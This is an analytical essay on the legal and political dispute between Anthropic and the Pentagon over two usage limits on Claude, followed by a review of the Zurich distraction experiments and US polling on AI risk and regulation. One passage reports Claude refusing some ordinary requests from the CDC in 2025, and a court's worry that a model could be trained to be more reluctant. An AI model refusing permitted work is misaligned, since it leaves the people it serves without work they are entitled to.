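The most damaging evidence against Anthropic comes from a court declaration by Michael. He said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request exceptions to the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had wanted any further role in operations. The company may well have meant to offer flexibility, but making a commander call for permission during an emergency is less predictable than a fixed ban and gives the company a supervisory role.

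Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about a military operation. Press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir, Shyam Sankar's employer, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the questions had made officials doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. This is weaker evidence because Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, Amodei told the Pentagon before the penalties that he had no objection to the use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

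### Refusing a customer

Anthropic's refusal fell short of a veto because it stopped the Pentagon from doing two things with Claude, but not with other vendors' models. Hegseth himself had told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the penalties (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Amodei had acknowledged that the Pentagon was entitled to choose its contractors, and promised to help it move to another one without disrupting operations. Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that if the model doesn't meet the government's needs, the government need not buy it (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

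Companies have refused lawful government uses of their products before. Over the past 15 years, drug makers, including Pfizer, have tried to stop American states from using their drugs in executions. This did not give them control of criminal justice, and states that wanted to continue looked for other drugs and methods. But supplies became so scarce that some states had to postpone executions. When every supplier refuses, the effect is nearly the same as a ban, even though no legislature has passed one.

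The same could happen with AI, because only a few companies build frontier models. More than 100 Google employees asked their company for similar limits on military use of its models that February, according to Fortune (2026). If Google and OpenAI had adopted Anthropic's two limits, the Pentagon would have had no equally good alternative. Each company would still have been within its rights, but their combined effect on government policy would have been much greater. If they had agreed to adopt the limits, they would also have faced the cartel charge.

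The timing of Anthropic's two limits also matters. They were in the terms from the start, and the Pentagon wanted to change them after it had come to rely on Claude. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove the model, which suggests how dependent it had become. Had Anthropic announced a new restriction at that stage, it could have left the military to choose between giving in and going without for months.

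Lin found undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model that the military is already running, and the government's lawyers stopped claiming otherwise. But the appeals court's majority worried that Anthropic could train a new version to be more reluctant to do certain work. The Pentagon cannot avoid this dependence by keeping the old version for ever, because, as the majority wrote, it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

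Something similar had happened on a small scale in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A refusal like that during a battle would be far more serious than a clause in a contract, because an officer can at least read the contract beforehand.

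However, this worry applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the Pentagon tests each version before using it. If the danger is dependence on one company's training, the remedy is to keep several suppliers and test their models thoroughly. Expelling one of the few good suppliers makes the Pentagon more dependent on the rest.

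### Whom Anthropic answers to

Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" raises the question of who can overrule them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. An unusual body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, holds a special class of stock that lets it elect some of the company's directors. Under the original plan, it would eventually elect a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic.

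Anthropic chose the first five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The first group included Jason Matheny of RAND; Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board; and Zach Robinson, who then ran the US arm of the EA charity Effective Ventures. A later trustee, Richard Fontaine, runs a national-security think tank in Washington. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became a trustee in January 2026, and Anthropic later announced that he would join as its chief global affairs officer. It is hard to call the trustees fully independent of Anthropic when they may go on to work there.

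The trust resembles OpenAI's old board, which also chose its own successors. One difference is that, under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Investors could therefore overrule the trustees if nearly all of them agreed, while voters and soldiers had no such power.

The trust probably makes a costly refusal easier to sustain. At an ordinary company, shareholders angry at losing the Pentagon's business could replace the directors. Anthropic's supporters would say this protection is the purpose of the trust, since a safety promise is worth little if investors can cancel it as soon as it becomes expensive. But the protection also means Amodei answers partly to a handful of people who choose one another. Lin's account of the negotiations features Amodei and his staff, not the trustees, so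 there is no sign that the trust directed the refusal.

The flotation in November 2026 brought in outside shareholders, who lose money when Anthropic turns business away, and obliged the company to publish its finances and main risks regularly, but it did not give the public a vote on any of this. Anthropic had already complained that the designation cost it billions of dollars in business and hurt its reputation before the share sale, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A listing need not weaken the trust, because the trust's power comes from stock that the public cannot buy. The concern is the shareholders' power to override the trust, since the big funds that buy into listed companies may care less about Anthropic's founding purpose than its early backers did.

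### The three tests, applied to both sides

Anthropic passes the authority test, since it was free to decide what terms to offer and the Pentagon was free to reject them. It does fairly well on openness, because the Pentagon knew about both limits from the beginning and Amodei published his reasons, though the idea of real-time phone calls came out only in court. It does worst on answerability. The Pentagon could contest the refusal by going to a competitor, but an ordinary citizen who thinks Amodei is wrong about autonomous weapons has no way to challenge him.

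The government's record on authority is mixed. It may choose its suppliers, and the appeals court has so far upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law. But Lin found that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid every military contractor to do any business with Anthropic. The government was also less open than the company. It announced the punishment publicly, but Anthropic saw the documents behind the designation only after suing. The appeals court's majority thought the lack of earlier notice did no harm, because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

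In principle, the government is far more answerable than Anthropic, since voters can remove a president and judges can overrule one. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her within a month. But Anthropic could afford a lawsuit, while a small contractor treated the same way might go out of business before a judge considered its complaint.

Many groups with little else in common backed Anthropic in the dispute. Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for Anthropic from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute and former secretaries of the armed services. TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, which had opposed California's AI safety bills, also supported the company. Joel Thayer filed the only brief listed on the government's side.

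Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented from the appeals ruling, warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic made a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The best defence of Anthropic's conduct is that a supplier may say no and the government may buy elsewhere, but if the ruling stands, only suppliers that can survive the designation will be able to refuse.

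## Experiments and surveys: distraction and public support

AI ethics critics say that warnings of extinction distract people from the harms AI already does. Accelerationists and US officials say that a small and peculiar group is imposing its fears on everyone else. Both claims are partly about what ordinary people think, and researchers can test that part with experiments and polls.

### The distraction argument

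*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) summarises the critics' argument that talk of extinction focuses on what AI might do one day, draws attention away from harms that people can already document, and suits the interests of technology companies. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published one of the best-known versions of this argument in *Scientific American* in 2023. The editors of *Nature* made a similar argument in June 2023, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial). Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who study technology and law, had already warned in *Nature* in 2016 that misguided fears about AI could divert resources.

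Politicians have repeated the argument. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, disinformation and child abuse material, though it did not rule out catastrophe. The paper also asks whose livelihood is at stake when wealthy people in rich countries treat extinction as the most important risk, since people in poorer countries already live with disinformation campaigns.

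The labs would gain from a shift in attention from present harms to extinction, because officials who worry about future models have to consult the people building them, whereas anyone with access to a hiring system can check it for bias. But critics still have to show that warnings of extinction took attention that present harms would otherwise have received. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions causal claims of this kind, such as some critics' argument that talk of extinction fed the hype and investment around AI. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development then made more people worry about extinction.

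### The Zurich experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 to see whether the warnings distract readers. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, through a site that pays people to take part in studies. They balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

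Participants in the three main groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about AI as an existential threat, another only about its immediate harms, and the third only about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

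The table shows how the answers of people who read about extinction differed from those of the control group. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. By convention, an adjusted value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
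|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
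| Impact of immediate harm | 2 (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm rose, though only one rise was clearly more than chance. If the warnings distracted people, the ratings should have fallen. Participants also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

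The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which only just missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance and is larger than several of the effects in the other direction. A critic could fairly say that the paper's title is a little too confident. But the fall did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each to rate every statement about immediate harms instead of one chosen at random. Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which seems right. Hoes was similarly cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

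### Attention that people have to ration

A participant can rate both extinction and biased software nine out of ten, because a high rating for one doesn't limit the rating for the other. A legislative committee with time for ten hearings a year has to divide that time between issues. If it devotes three hearings to rogue AI, it has seven left for everything else, even if every member cares about bias as much as before. Newspapers and foundations face similar limits on space and money. The experiments also measured people's reactions to five headlines in one sitting, not the effect of reading such headlines for years.

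*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, therefore treats the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions. The review discusses that result alongside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around social, economic and environmental harms. Hoes and Gilardi themselves cite a study of British headlines which found that alarmist coverage of AI often raises existential themes. The study does not show what newspapers would have printed in place of that coverage.

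Nobody seems to have run an equally direct test on hearings, news coverage or grants. One way to test hearings and coverage would be to look at sudden bursts of news about extinction, such as the coverage of the statement that leading scientists and chief executives signed in May 2023, and check whether stories or hearings about present harms became rarer in the following weeks. A simple count would not be enough, because ChatGPT increased interest in every kind of AI risk at once, and coverage of bias could have grown even if attention to extinction held it back. A test on grants would need to establish what donors would otherwise have funded. A donor who fears catastrophe might otherwise have paid for malaria nets, in which case researchers who study bias lost nothing.

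There is some indirect evidence about the labs' supposed gains. Most of the largest labs fought SB 1047, a bill about catastrophe, so legislators' interest in catastrophe did not give those labs the agenda they wanted. The warnings have not made the public trust the companies either. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Talk of extinction may not hold attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that campaigns built around extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation, and that people became more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health.

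### An unrepresentative movement

Effective altruists differ demographically from the public. Forlini cites a 2024 survey by the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in which 68.8% of members were male, 75% were white, 70% leaned left, and the average age was 32.4.

For comparison, AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely US voters, weighted by characteristics such as gender and race. The sample was 48% male and 71% white, with almost equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Compared with US voters, then, effective altruists differ markedly in sex, age and politics but little in race. The EA survey doesn't cover the AI safety movement as a whole, which overlaps only partly with EA.

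If a group's members are unrepresentative, outsiders have reason to check whether it shares their priorities, but that doesn't show the group is imposing anything. Few pension campaigners are 25, for example, but a 25-year-old may still agree with them.

### What Americans tell pollsters

*Politico* commissioned a poll of 2,064 US adults, which the London firm Public First (not the super PAC network of the same name) conducted online from 13 to 15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. That share was 70% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among those who had voted for Trump.

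Forlini cites the 63% after writing that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign against AI "doomerism". The poll cannot show this, because the interviews started the day before Trump's posts about a hoax and finished the day after. Other polls suggest that opinion about the pace of AI hardly changed during the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of adults held that view in February, while 2% said AI was advancing too slowly. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes a survey of 2,140 adults in late September, after two weeks of warnings and counter-attacks, in which the figures were 64% and 8%. The questions were not identical, but the public was evidently uneasy long before the labs' chief executives called for a slowdown, which counts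 against the suggestion that a September "psyop" created the alarm.

There is less agreement on how far to slow down. When *Politico*'s pollster offered two positions, 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, and 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

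Regulation is more popular than a pause. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March (*AI Topline*, 2026) and found that 65%, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

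These people do not necessarily share the safety movement's fears. Quinnipiac found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when it asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Labow reports that about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritize protecting American workers. Ethics critics could cite much of this to support their own views.

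### Who asked, and how

Advocates paid for some of the most favourable polls. A June poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, found that 65% preferred compulsory government review of the most advanced models before release and 22% voluntary review. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which has campaigned against the development of superintelligence, commissioned a survey of 1,004 likely voters in February. FLI's *AI Principles* (2026) gives the full wording. One item proposed a ban on building superintelligence until there was both broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and kept under human control, and strong public support for building it. In response, 69% agreed, 9% disagreed and 24% were not sure. The item included no argument against a ban, and people tend to agree with statements that sound prudent.

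AIPI's poll shows how much the alternatives matter. AIPI asked the same voters to choose between three policies, two at a time. "No regulation" would leave all responsibility with users. "Guardrails" would require companies to take safety measures against extreme risks. A "ban" would temporarily outlaw building anything more powerful than existing systems.

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% guardrails, 8% no regulation |
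| A ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| A ban or guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |

AIPI's results would let a campaigner truthfully say that 63% of voters want a ban, or an opponent that only 21% do. Most of these voters seem to want rules, and to accept a ban only if the alternative is no rules at all. AIPI deserves credit for publishing all three results, and the independent polls also find support for regulation. But they don't support a claim that most Americans want the indefinite halt that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed.

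The wording of questions about extinction matters too. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June in which 27% said humanity was *likely* to go extinct because of AI, far fewer than the 63% in *Politico*'s poll. The two results are compatible, since someone who puts the chance at one in ten might call it a moderate risk but would not call it likely.

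Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten did not name it. People who expected AI to kill everyone would presumably rank it among their top two issues, so many of these respondents were probably expressing unease rather than a considered forecast. Opinions held this loosely can change quickly, and they put little pressure on politicians, which leaves organised groups, including the safety movement and the AI companies, more room to influence policy.

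### What a majority can authorise

The polls considerably weaken the charge of minority rule. Most people, including most Republicans, think AI is moving too fast, so a campaigner who says this is expressing a majority view.

A critic might reply that the movement's money created the public's fear of AI. The Zurich experiments show that five headlines can raise people's estimate of what AI might do, so years of campaigning may well have had some effect. But public persuasion is a legitimate way for a minority to become a majority. It becomes objectionable when the persuaders hide who they are or who pays them, and that objection applies to both super PAC networks.

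Majority support gives much less justification to anyone who wants to act without legal authority. Even if most people on a street want a noisy bar closed, none of them is entitled to padlock the door. A private slowdown pact or a developer's pivotal act would need authority that no poll can give. The same surveys suggest that the public would not choose to give private bodies that authority anyway. In AIPI's poll, 62% wanted the government to set and enforce safety standards, while 24% wanted companies to set their own. FLI found 69% support for a statement that the big decisions about AI should be guided by the public, "not set only by executives or officials". That figure is less useful because the statement also opposed monopolies and called for sharing AI's benefits, and respondents could not accept one part and reject another.

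Legislators can act on public opinion, but voters do not agree on which party to trust on AI. Fox News found in December 2025 that eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to AI over a rapid one, but *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported little agreement on who should regulate it. Labow reported that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

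By the same distinction, low public support does not make the power of the movement's opponents illegitimate. According to Labow, only 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, but Trump has the same legal power to veto an AI bill as a popular president would.
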